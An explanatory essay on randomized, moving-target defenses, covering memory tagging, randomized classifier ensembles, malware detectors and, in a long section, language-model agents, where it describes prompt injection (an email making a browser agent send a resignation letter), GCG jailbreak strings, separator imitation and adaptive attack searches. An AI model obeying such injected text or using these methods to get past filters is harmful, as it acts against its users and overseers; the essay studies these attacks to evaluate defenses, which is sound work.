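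Four bits allow only 16 values, so a stray pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching a random tag. A 28-bit layout is much harder to guess, but with tags the processor can stop the program at the moment of the error, which also helps the owner find the flaw. An attack that needs three independent matches in a row would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts. The software that hands out memory can also give neighboring blocks different tags, so that an overflow from one block into the next always causes a mismatch. Like a random layout, a random tag is useful only while the attacker can't read it.

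Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement uses hardware protection of this kind. According to Rontea (2026), a commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog, a small team developed a working attack on the macOS kernel on Apple's M5 hardware in less than a week. Rontea reports this secondhand and doesn't explain how the team got past the protection. Even if the account is accurate, one successful attack by specialists isn't enough to tell how many others the hardware prevents or how much harder it makes them.

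## Image and malware classifiers: random choice among models

When software is identical on every machine, an attacker can prepare on his own copy. The same is true of a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as kinds of road sign or harmless and malicious apps. Attackers can mislead it with an *adversarial example*, an input with small changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier mislabel it. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) cites a demonstration in which small stickers on the road could make Tesla's Autopilot steer a car into the opposite lane.

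An attacker with a copy of a neural network can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's error. In a standard attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats. Tests often use CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photos in ten categories, and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) tested an ordinary network that labeled 88 percent of these photos correctly. The attack reduced its accuracy to 0.

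The most common remedy is *adversarial training*, which means training the network on attacked photos with the correct labels. In the same test, it raised accuracy under attack to 42 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered photos to 83 percent. A defender can also keep several models and pick one at random for each input.

### Two models that fail differently

Suppose a defender picks between two models by coin flip, and no single alteration fools both. Any one attack then fails at least half the time, even if the attacker has copies of both models.

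*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with inputs that are points on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to class A. The rest belong to class B and are split evenly between −1 and 1. Model 1 classifies anything below −0.5 as B, and model 2 classifies anything above 0.5 as B. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The last row of the table adds a rule that isn't in the paper's example.

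| Defender's rule | Errors without an attack | Errors under the best attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always model 1 | 25% | 100% |
| Always model 2 | 25% | 100% |
| Coin flip between the two | 25% | 75% |
| Always answer A | 50% | 50% |

The attacker moves the B inputs to 0, where both models are wrong, so the coin flip doesn't help with those. But he can move each A input from 0 either to −1, which fools only model 1, or to 1, which fools only model 2. The coin flip therefore saves half of the A inputs, or a quarter of the total.

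Someone who must use these two models should mix them, but as the last row shows, a fixed rule that ignores the input does better under attack. That rule does worse when nobody is attacking, so the best choice also depends on how common attacks are.

The attacker benefits from randomizing too. If he always moved the A inputs to 1, the defender could always use model 1 and cut the error rate to 50 percent. By moving them left or right with equal probability, he keeps the error rate at 75 percent whichever model the defender uses. Meunier and colleagues prove a version of von Neumann's minimax theorem for this contest, in which both sides have infinitely many choices. The lowest error rate a defender can guarantee by mixing models equals the highest an attacker can guarantee by mixing alterations. An exact equilibrium may not exist, but there are always approximate ones, as close to exact as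 desired. The proof requires a strictly zero-sum game, a limit on how far inputs can move, and mild technical conditions on how the game scores errors. It also assumes one attempt per input.

Pinot and colleagues had already proved that for any fixed model, some mixture of two models does better against its own worst attack. The second model in the mixture is the best response to the best attack on the first. Their proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize and that altering an input costs him something. If a successful error is worth 1 to him and each alteration costs $\lambda$, the theorem covers mixtures that use the first model with probability

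$$\alpha>\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the defender has to use the first model more than 90 percent of the time. An alteration that fools only the second model then works less than 10 percent of the time, too rarely to justify the attacker's penalty for making it. As the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks, the defender has to use the first model closer to every time, and the theorem doesn't apply when $\lambda=0$. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum improvement, so the gain could be tiny.

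The improvement looked large in experiments that combined an adversarially trained network, used 80 percent of the time, with a second network trained on attacks against the first.

| Photos | Defense | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture of two | 80% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | Adversarial training | 58% | 26% |
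| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | Mixture of two | 56% | 40% |

Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of models on CIFAR-10 and improved accuracy on attacked photos by just over one percentage point compared with adversarial training, without losing accuracy on unaltered photos. Training took about four times as long with two models, eight times with three and twelve times with four. They could not guarantee that this training reached the equilibrium. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later offered a method whose idealized, continuous form provably reaches it.

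The two experiments used different networks and attacks, so the 13-point and one-point figures could both be correct. But accuracy under attack depends on how good the attack is, and random defenses are unusually hard to attack well.

### Attacking the average

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe a 2018 defense that applied random transformations to each image before classifying it. Its designers reported that this made a network much more robust. Attackers later got past it by applying the same kinds of transformations to the image while developing their alteration.

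The general method is *expectation over transformation*. The attacker can't know which random choice the defender will make, so he looks for an alteration that works well on average over many of them. If $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are sample draws of the defender's randomness, he chooses the alteration $\delta$ that maximizes

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(f_{r_i}(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is its correct label, $f_{r_i}$ is the classifier given by the $i$-th random draw, and $L$ measures its error. Each step of the attack follows the average of the $m$ directions. With a mixture of two models, the attacker doesn't need samples because he can weight each model by its known probability, as Pinot and colleagues did in their tests.

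Attacking the average of the models is most dangerous when they share a weakness. Suppose one alteration completely fools model 1 but doesn't affect model 2, and another is just strong enough to fool both. If the defender picks a model by coin flip, the first alteration works half the time and the second always works. An attacker who studies only model 1 will probably find the first, but one who attacks the average can find the second.

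But the average can also mislead the attacker. In the example with the line, model 1 gives an input at position $x$ the score $-x-\tfrac12$, model 2 gives it $x-\tfrac12$, and each answers B if its score is positive. The average score is

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(-x-\tfrac12\right)+\left(x-\tfrac12\right)\right]=-\tfrac12$$

at every position. An attacker who follows the average score finds no direction worth taking and leaves the A inputs at 0, where both models are right. Moving them either way would have fooled one model half the time. A researcher who tested the mixture with this attack would conclude that the A inputs are perfectly safe.

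*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) argues that the usual averaged PGD attack gives a false sense of security about randomized ensembles, in which the defender picks one of several models for each input. The paper introduces an attack designed for these ensembles, and under it they were more vulnerable than single networks with adversarial training. This result casts serious doubt on the 55 percent in the table above, but not on the theorem, which establishes only that some better mixture exists.

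### Submitting the same input again

If a defender makes a new random choice for every input, an attacker who gets several tries can submit the same file until a choice works in his favor, which is easier than designing a better attack. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier labels a particular input correctly on one try. If the draws are independent, the probability that it does so on all of $N$ tries is

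$$p^N.$$

With $p=0.99$ and $N=100$, this is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$.

A defender could instead draw the randomness once and keep it. The classifier then always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a failed attempt is useless. Suppose each attacked input is classified correctly with probability $p=0.99$ under fresh draws. A fixed draw will, on average, misclassify 1 percent of these inputs every time they are submitted, and never misclassify the rest.

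| Tries with each input | Inputs never mislabeled, fresh draws | Inputs never mislabeled, fixed draw |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |

Both versions make the same number of errors. If an attacker submits 100 inputs 100 times each, each version makes about 100 errors in 10,000 answers. The fixed version makes all of them on one input, while fresh draws spread them over about 63 inputs.

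Whether fresh draws or a fixed version is worse for the defender depends on what the attacker needs. Fresh draws help an attacker who needs to get only one malicious program past a company's scanner, which may be enough to compromise the company. A spammer wants to get through repeatedly. Against the fixed version, he can look for the one message in a hundred that the filter misses and send it a million times. With fresh draws, no message would get through more than 1 percent of the time.

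Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated tries affect *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The vote makes the answer steadier, but even with the original design's 100 copies, repeated tries brought the method's accuracy below that of a version with fixed noise.

### Fixing the seed

An attacker who learns a defense's fixed noise can design an alteration for it. To test how much this matters, Lucas and colleagues made fixed versions of three published defenses by resetting the random seed before every prediction, then attacked the fixed and random versions with PGD.

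For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally accurate once the vote included five or more copies. They were also nearly identical for a defense that adds noise to an image and then adjusts it to look more like the training data. The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Here the seed made a difference:

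| Noise in DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| Three patterns in rotation | 88% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues emphasize that the fixed version keeps about three quarters of the accuracy, so most of the protection must come from removing the noise. That seems right, but the other 21 points are a large loss. They may depend more on changing the noise during the attack than on keeping it secret. In the rows in between, two alternating patterns recover most of the difference, although they are hardly more secret than one. PGD takes many small steps, and if the noise changes between steps, each step may undo part of the last. An attack designed for both patterns at once might do much better, in which case some of the 88 percent would be due to a weak attack.

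Randomized smoothing also loses its mathematical guarantee if the attacker knows the noise in advance, and a test can't measure that loss. With fresh noise, the guarantee is that no alteration below a certain size will change the result, apart from a small chance of error. The proof fails when the noise is known because it treats the noisy copies as a fair random sample.

A fixed version of a random defense is at least easier to check. Lucas and colleagues propose exhaustively searching a small subset of the possible alterations and comparing the result with what PGD finds in the same subset. They tried this on a non-random defense that makes gradients hard to follow. A single run of PGD found 63 percent of the images known to be vulnerable, and the exhaustive search found 95 percent. On an undefended network, the figures were 92 and 98 percent. The defense had mostly made the weaknesses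 harder to find. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a random defense also test a fixed version of it.

### Models that expire

Some defenders change the models themselves over time, as in model rotation. Song and colleagues' fMTD system does this inside each car or other device. When the device's computer is idle, it copies the factory model several times, randomly changes the copies' parameters and retrains them. Each device ends up with its own set of models, which an attacker would need physical access to copy.

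In use, the device runs each input through its models and takes the majority answer. If the models disagree too much, it treats the input as an attack and can ask the driver to decide. Disagreement helps detect attacks because an attack that carries over to a new model often produces a different wrong answer from the one the attacker wanted.

Song and colleagues found that attacks designed for the factory model fooled a new model 7 to 17 percent of the time. If three models failed independently at those rates, an attack would fool at least two of them 1.4 to 7.7 percent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because all the models were derived from the same one and are likely to share weaknesses.

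Starting from the altered factory model made training up to four times faster than starting from scratch. Running several models takes more computation than running one, and a car has limited computing power, so the system can run its models one at a time and stop once enough agree. This made classification up to five times faster than running all of them.

Morphence is meant for a service that answers queries from the public. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes both the original and an improved version. Morphence generates ten models in much the same way as fMTD, retrains each on differently shifted or rotated images, and gives some or most of them adversarial training. For each query, the original version runs all ten and returns the most confident model's answer. The improved version first checks whether the input looks unusual, and if so uses only the models with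 adversarial training. After a set number of queries, 1,000 in the experiments, the service discards all ten models and switches to a new pool prepared in advance.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with nine of the ten models adversarially trained:

| Attack | Undefended model | Adversarial training | Original Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
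| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 28.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 45.1% |
| SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 70.1% |

Unlike adversarial training, Morphence keeps nearly all of the undefended model's accuracy on unaltered photos. The results under attack are harder to interpret because Amich and colleagues designed the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks for the original base model, so these rows show how well such attacks carry over to the pool. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, often didn't carry over, but PGD did, and the original Morphence was no safer against it than the undefended model. An attacker who had copies of the ten models and attacked them together would presumably do better with either method.

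The SPSA attack is a fairer test because it queries the pool itself. Amich and colleagues also used it to check whether replacing the pool stops old attacks from working. They collected alterations that had fooled the first pool and tried them on the next four. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 87 percent of the alterations no longer worked, compared with only 21 percent on CIFAR-10.

A low query limit also requires a lot of training. At ten queries a second, a pool of ten models with a limit of 1,000 queries lasts 100 seconds, so the owner has to finish training ten new models in that time. A reserve of finished pools only delays the shortage. An owner who needs an hour per pool would have to raise the limit to 36,000 queries or pay for 36 times as much training capacity. Attackers could make this worse by sending queries to use up the pools.

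### Tests on malware detectors

Amich et al. and Song et al. tested their own designs. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked their own defense, StratDef, which picks at random from models of different types, and three such defenses that other groups had built for images. Those three were the original Morphence; DeepMTD, which closely resembles fMTD; and MTDeep, which picks a model by solving the same kind of game as the airport program ARMOR.

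The detectors represented each program as a list of features that are present or absent, such as permissions or calls to the operating system. The attacker had to get malware labeled as harmless without removing anything the malware needed to work. Rashid and Such changed these lists rather than the programs, so their results assume that an attacker could make matching changes to real software.

They considered two attackers, neither of whom knew that the detector was a moving target. One could only submit programs and see the answers. The other also had the detector's training data. Each could attack in two ways:

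1. In a *transfer attack*, he trains four substitute models of different types, alters a malicious program until it fools at least three of them, and then submits it to the real detector.
2. In a *query attack*, he adds features from harmless programs to the malware and checks the detector's answer after each change, until it says "harmless".

Even the attacker without the training data did well. The table gives the share of this attacker's attempts that got past each detector, including the ordinary defenses that Rashid and Such tested for comparison.

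| Data | Transfer attack, highest | Query attack, average | Query attack, highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DREBIN (Android) | 96% | 72% | 99% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 42% | 69% | 91% |

The transfer figures count only programs that had already fooled the substitutes, so they overstate the share of all malware that would get through. The Windows detectors were harder to fool mainly because the attacker could only add features to Windows programs, but could also remove some from Android programs. Most detectors failed within 100 queries on Android and 150 on Windows. An attacker with the training data could start by adding the features most common in harmless programs, and usually needed even fewer queries.

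Two of the defenses varied very little. DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle, and its answers almost never changed. The best strategy MTDeep's solver computed was to use a single model all the time, so its choice of model was not random. Once an altered program got past either defense, it did so again on all 100 further tries.

StratDef did best against transfer attacks, although its own designers reported that result. On the Windows data, a program that had already evaded StratDef got through on 53 percent of later tries, compared with 100 percent for the other defenses. This makes a successful attack less valuable, but not by much for an attacker who can try again. If each try were independent, the program would have about a 98 percent chance of getting through at least once in five tries.

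Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker can detect random choice among models by submitting the same program 100 times and checking whether the answers vary. To find Morphence's query limit, the number of queries after which it changes its pool of models, Rashid and Such submitted one program 10,000 times and recorded when the answer changed. From the timing, they inferred a limit of about 1,000, which was correct for their setup. On a busy service, other customers' queries would also count toward the limit and make it harder to measure. But an attacker who needs fewer than 150 queries can often finish before the pool changes, even without knowing the limit.

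In many of the tests, the most resistant defense was *veto voting*, which uses no randomness. A program counts as malware if any one of several models classifies it as malware, so an attacker has to evade all of them at once, as with the two variants of a web server that check each other. But the models' false alarms add up, and Rashid and Such consider the resulting rate too high for practical use. Morphence also raised more false alarms than most defenses. StratDef had a better balance between catching attacks and leaving harmless programs alone.

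### How long to keep a random draw

Pinot and colleagues measure a single attempt by an attacker who is penalized for each alteration, while Lucas and colleagues let the attacker retry without penalty. This difference explains much of their disagreement about whether randomness helps, but what the attacker knows and whether he can change his input between tries also matter.

Suppose a defender has two models, and an attacker has prepared one input that fools each of them but none that fools both. These are his chances of at least one success:

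| Defender's choice | Attacker's method | 1 try | 2 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model, known to the attacker | The input that fools it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drawn once and kept secret | The same input every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Drawn once and kept secret | Each input in turn | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A fresh draw for every try | Either input | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |

If an attacker has only one input, the defender is safest drawing a model in secret and keeping it, since an input that fails once will keep failing. If the attacker has both inputs, drawing a new model for each attempt is somewhat better at first, because a failure doesn't reveal which input to use next. The same is true of guessing a memory layout. If an attacker has found a single input that fools both models, every entry in the table becomes 100 percent.

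Cars with fMTD are close to the case in the second row. An attacker can't adapt stickers on a road to each passing car, and a car that reads them correctly will probably keep doing so until its models change. The danger comes from the size of the fleet. If each of 1,000 cars relied on one new model, stickers that fool a new model 7 to 17 percent of the time would mislead 70 to 170 cars on average.

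A public malware scanner is in a worse position, because attackers can change their files after every answer. Rashid and Such recommend using models of very different types, changing them on a schedule that users can't influence, and watching for series of related queries. Watching for related queries may do more than the randomness itself. If a scanner draws a new model for each query and stops each attacked file 99 percent of the time, cutting an attacker off after 10 tries instead of 100 raises the chance of stopping every attempt from 37 to 90 percent. The attacker can get around this limit by spreading tries over many accounts, so the scanner would have to compare files, not just count queries per account.

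## Language-model agents: changing prompts, filters and models

A language-model agent acts on what it reads, unlike a malware scanner, which only labels files. An adversary can therefore carry out a *prompt injection* by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent then follows. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates one on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The attacker sends the user an email telling the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and resigns on the user's behalf.

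This is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email as one long text, with no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. A *jailbreak* is a related attack in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer out of the model. Unlike a jailbreaker, who sees every reply, someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't, but he can often open his own account with the same agent and practice there.

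### Random changes and a vote

GCG, an automated jailbreak from 2023, searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when the attacker adds it to a forbidden request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings usually stop working if about a tenth of their characters change. Their defense uses this weakness:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and changes a small percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
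2. The model answers every copy, and a classifier checks each answer for forbidden content.
3. If more than half of the answers contain forbidden content, the defense returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless answers.

Suppose each altered copy leads to a harmless answer with probability $\alpha$. With $N$ copies, the user gets a harmless answer with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

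| Chance that one copy is harmless | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 37% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 3% |

Two copies always help, because a tie counts as harmless. With ten copies, the vote nearly always stops an attack that random changes usually disrupt, but it makes an attack that usually survives them more likely to succeed.

GCG belongs in the top row. It succeeded 98 percent of the time against the model Vicuna and about half the time against Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut these rates to 14 and 3 percent with two copies, and to below 1 percent with eight or more. Against PAIR, a jailbreak written in ordinary language, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it did much better on GPT-3.5. Later comparisons also found its protection uneven. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold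 Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), SmoothLLM scored between 0.18 and 0.84 against eight attacks, while the paper's own defense scored at least 0.92 against all of them.

Robey and colleagues also built a version of GCG to defeat SmoothLLM, but it did no better than the original. This adaptive test was narrow because the new attack still relied on the same kind of fragile string. An adaptive opponent would more likely switch to ordinary language.

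The defense multiplies computation by the number of copies, but the copies can run in parallel to limit the delay. It also makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavorable and instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

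Robey and colleagues report that they could avoid most of the loss by answering the unaltered prompt whenever at least one altered copy produced a harmless answer. But a GCG prompt would normally pass that check, and the model would then answer the original attack. This version, as they describe it, seems unlikely to protect as well as the first.

Random character changes suit agents even less than chatbots. Changing 5 percent of characters would corrupt a 20-character email address about 64 percent of the time, and the agent could then send a message to the wrong person.

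### New separators for every request

A developer can also vary the agent's own prompt instead of the user's text. Many developers put *separators*, such as brackets, around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the separators can imitate the closing one, so that the instructions after it seem to come from the developer.

*Polymorphic prompt assembling* picks a different pair of separators at random for every request. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, generated 84 pairs by repeatedly altering the ones that had best resisted a set of strong attacks. They assume that an attacker who guesses the right pair always succeeds. If a wrong guess still succeeds with average probability $\bar P$, an attacker who knows the whole list of $n$ pairs succeeds with probability

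$$\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar P.$$

With 84 pairs and $\bar P=5$ percent, this is 6.1 percent. With 1,000 pairs it is 5.1 percent, and no number of pairs can bring it below 5 percent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from attacks that succeed without the right separator, which more randomness can't stop.

Wang and colleagues tried 1,200 known attacks, five times each, on an agent that summarized text. The attacks succeeded 1.8 percent of the time with GPT-3.5, 1.9 percent with GPT-4, 4.3 percent with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2 percent with Llama 3.3. The random choice took 0.06 milliseconds per request, and they saw no loss of quality on ordinary prompts.

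It is unclear how much of this protection comes from the randomness. The main test didn't compare the defense with the same agent undefended, or with one good pair of separators that never changed. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues used the same list of separators with five wordings of the instruction that explains them. Attacks succeeded 21 percent of the time with the best wording and 95 percent with the worst, so a developer could randomize the separators and still have almost no protection. All of these results come from fixed attacks, and Wang and colleagues leave adaptive ones to future work.

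The fixed list is also vulnerable to leaks. If the agent reveals a pair of separators in a reply, an attacker can keep trying that pair until the agent picks it again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) addresses this by creating a new pair for each request from a 128-bit random number. On Llama 3.3, one newer attack succeeded 88 percent of the time against the fixed list and 38 percent against the new separators. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45 and 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

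Secrecy can't explain the improvement on Llama, because the attack was a fixed text that didn't use the separators, and the agent never revealed any in those runs. More likely, the new separators were clearer. Each was long and contained the word "BEGIN" or "END", features that Wang and colleagues had found helpful. A test with one fixed pair in the new format would settle this. Dorzhiev and Liu also didn't test an attacker who reuses a leaked pair, which is the attack their design should prevent.

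The defense adds at most a few milliseconds of delay. In a small check with 100 ordinary requests, answers were as good with the defense as without it.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defenses against attackers who could adapt to each one. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

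Eight of the defenses were tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions. In each of 80 scenarios, an automated search had up to 800 tries to find an injection that worked. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses a fixed text. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
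|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

The medians include only scenarios in which the search succeeded. Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt with delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters that look for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times.

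The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, but the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack but failed against the adaptive search most of the time. PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

The twelve defenses did not include SmoothLLM, polymorphic prompts or random routing, so these figures don't measure them directly. Of the twelve, Spotlighting is the most similar to polymorphic prompts, and Nasr and colleagues saw no difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without it. Attackers evidently didn't need to defeat the delimiters, so choosing new ones at random probably would not have stopped them.

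Results for MELON's hidden request suggest that secrecy helps a little. On Llama 3.3, the attack search succeeded in 95 percent of scenarios with the full design and in 76 percent without information about the defense.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people and 20,000 dollars in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2 to 0.3 percent worked, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, as with image and malware classifiers.

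These tests favor the attacker in one respect, because the automated search had access to the agent's response to each attempt and to the filters' confidence scores. Someone who plants text for a stranger's agent to find would learn much less, unless they practiced on the same product first.

The results also undermine Robey and colleagues' argument that SmoothLLM leaves the attacker to do most of the computing. They reasoned that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 per prompt. But if an attacker needs only 13 tries, a defense that runs ten copies of each prompt has to run the model 130 times. Although the 256,000 and 13 figures come from different kinds of attack, the defender can no longer assume that the attacker will do more of the computing.

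A later adaptive test, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations that were supposed to keep secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that software can protect a known secret, but finding a known secret in a reply is much easier than telling whether the user really wanted to send an email.

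Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside text, because injected instructions can't change the plan and most of the selected attacks would certainly fail. Such agents don't need to be unpredictable, but they can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read.

### Routing requests among models

A developer can also send each request to one of several language models, chosen at random. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists this as a moving-target defense and mentions the computing power it requires, but gives no figures. There seems to be no public test of random routing among production models, against either fixed or adaptive attacks.

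If the router picks model $i$ with probability $w_i$, and a particular injection works on that model with probability $a_i$, the injection succeeds with probability

$$\sum_i w_i\,a_i.$$

An injection's success rate under random routing is an average of its success rates on the individual models, so random routing can't do better against any one injection than the model that resists it best. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 30 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 Mini. Choosing between the two with equal probability would let the attack through 15 percent of the time, while always using GPT-5 Mini would stop it.

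As with image classifiers, routing could still help if the models had different weaknesses, so that attackers needed a different injection for each. The 2026 test of secret-keeping gives only indirect evidence on this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed every secret within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so after more rounds. A pool of these three would have contained no safe model, but the result doesn't show whether the same attacks worked on all of them. A direct test would compare the success of attackers who adapt to the whole pool with their success against its strongest model alone.

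A router that picks a new model at random for each step of a task can also help an attacker who tries only once. An injected email may stay in the agent's context for the rest of the task, so every new pick is another chance that a vulnerable model will read it. Picking one model per task avoids this.

Random routing adds little delay because each request needs only one model run. However, the developer has to keep every model available and test the agent's prompts and tools with each. Including a weaker model also lowers average quality. Without any defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and Llama 3.3 completed 57 percent, so an even split between them would complete about 65 percent.

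### Finding attacks first and updating the agent

Developers can also replace the agent's model each time they find a way to attack it. For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model to search for injections by trial and error. This attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises the injection several times. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent to resist the injections that worked, and also uses them to improve its monitoring and safety instructions. In December 2025 it said that all Atlas users had received a model trained this way.

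OpenAI's automated attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see, and OpenAI can spend far more on computing than most of them. OpenAI also imitates attacks that it observes in use, which gives outsiders some influence over what the agent learns. Despite these advantages, Fortune (2025) reported in October, the month Atlas came out, that several users had already demonstrated successful injections.

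Updating protects users only if each new version is harder to attack than the last. In the scenarios where the search broke GPT-5 Mini without a defense, it took a median of 58 tries. If an agent were that easy to attack after every update, and each try took a minute, an attacker would have a new injection in about an hour. With weekly updates, the agent would be protected less than 1 percent of the time. All users also receive the same new model, so one successful injection may work against any of them until the next update.

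OpenAI's training may work better than earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues tested three models that developers had trained on fixed collections of attacks, and all three failed. One of them, Meta SecAlign, let through 5 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96 percent of adaptive ones. In research on images, training has produced real robustness only when new attacks were generated during training, and only against the kinds of attack included. OpenAI's method is closer to this because its attacker keeps searching for attacks that work on the current agent.

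But OpenAI hasn't published attack success rates from before and after the update, and no independent comparison seems to be public. Low attack success rates on existing test sets wouldn't be enough evidence. *RAISED* (2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, already resists most injections in two standard tests without any added defense, but GPT-5 Mini also had a perfect score against AgentDojo's fixed attack. A convincing comparison would give the same adaptive attackers the same number of tries against the old and new versions, and include attackers that OpenAI didn't use in training.

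OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need for a task, and to check carefully when the agent asks for permission to buy something or send an email. An agent without access to the user's inbox can't send a resignation letter from it, even if an injection succeeds.

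## Go programs: retraining against retrained attackers

Go programs provide better evidence than the updates to OpenAI's browser agent on whether replacing a model removes the attacker's target. Researchers have attacked a Go program, attacked it again after its developer retrained it, and published both sides' win rates and compute use.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. As in chess, a perfect player would not need to randomize, but no program plays perfectly.

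KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo's December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits to outplay the best humans.

### An attack on a frozen copy

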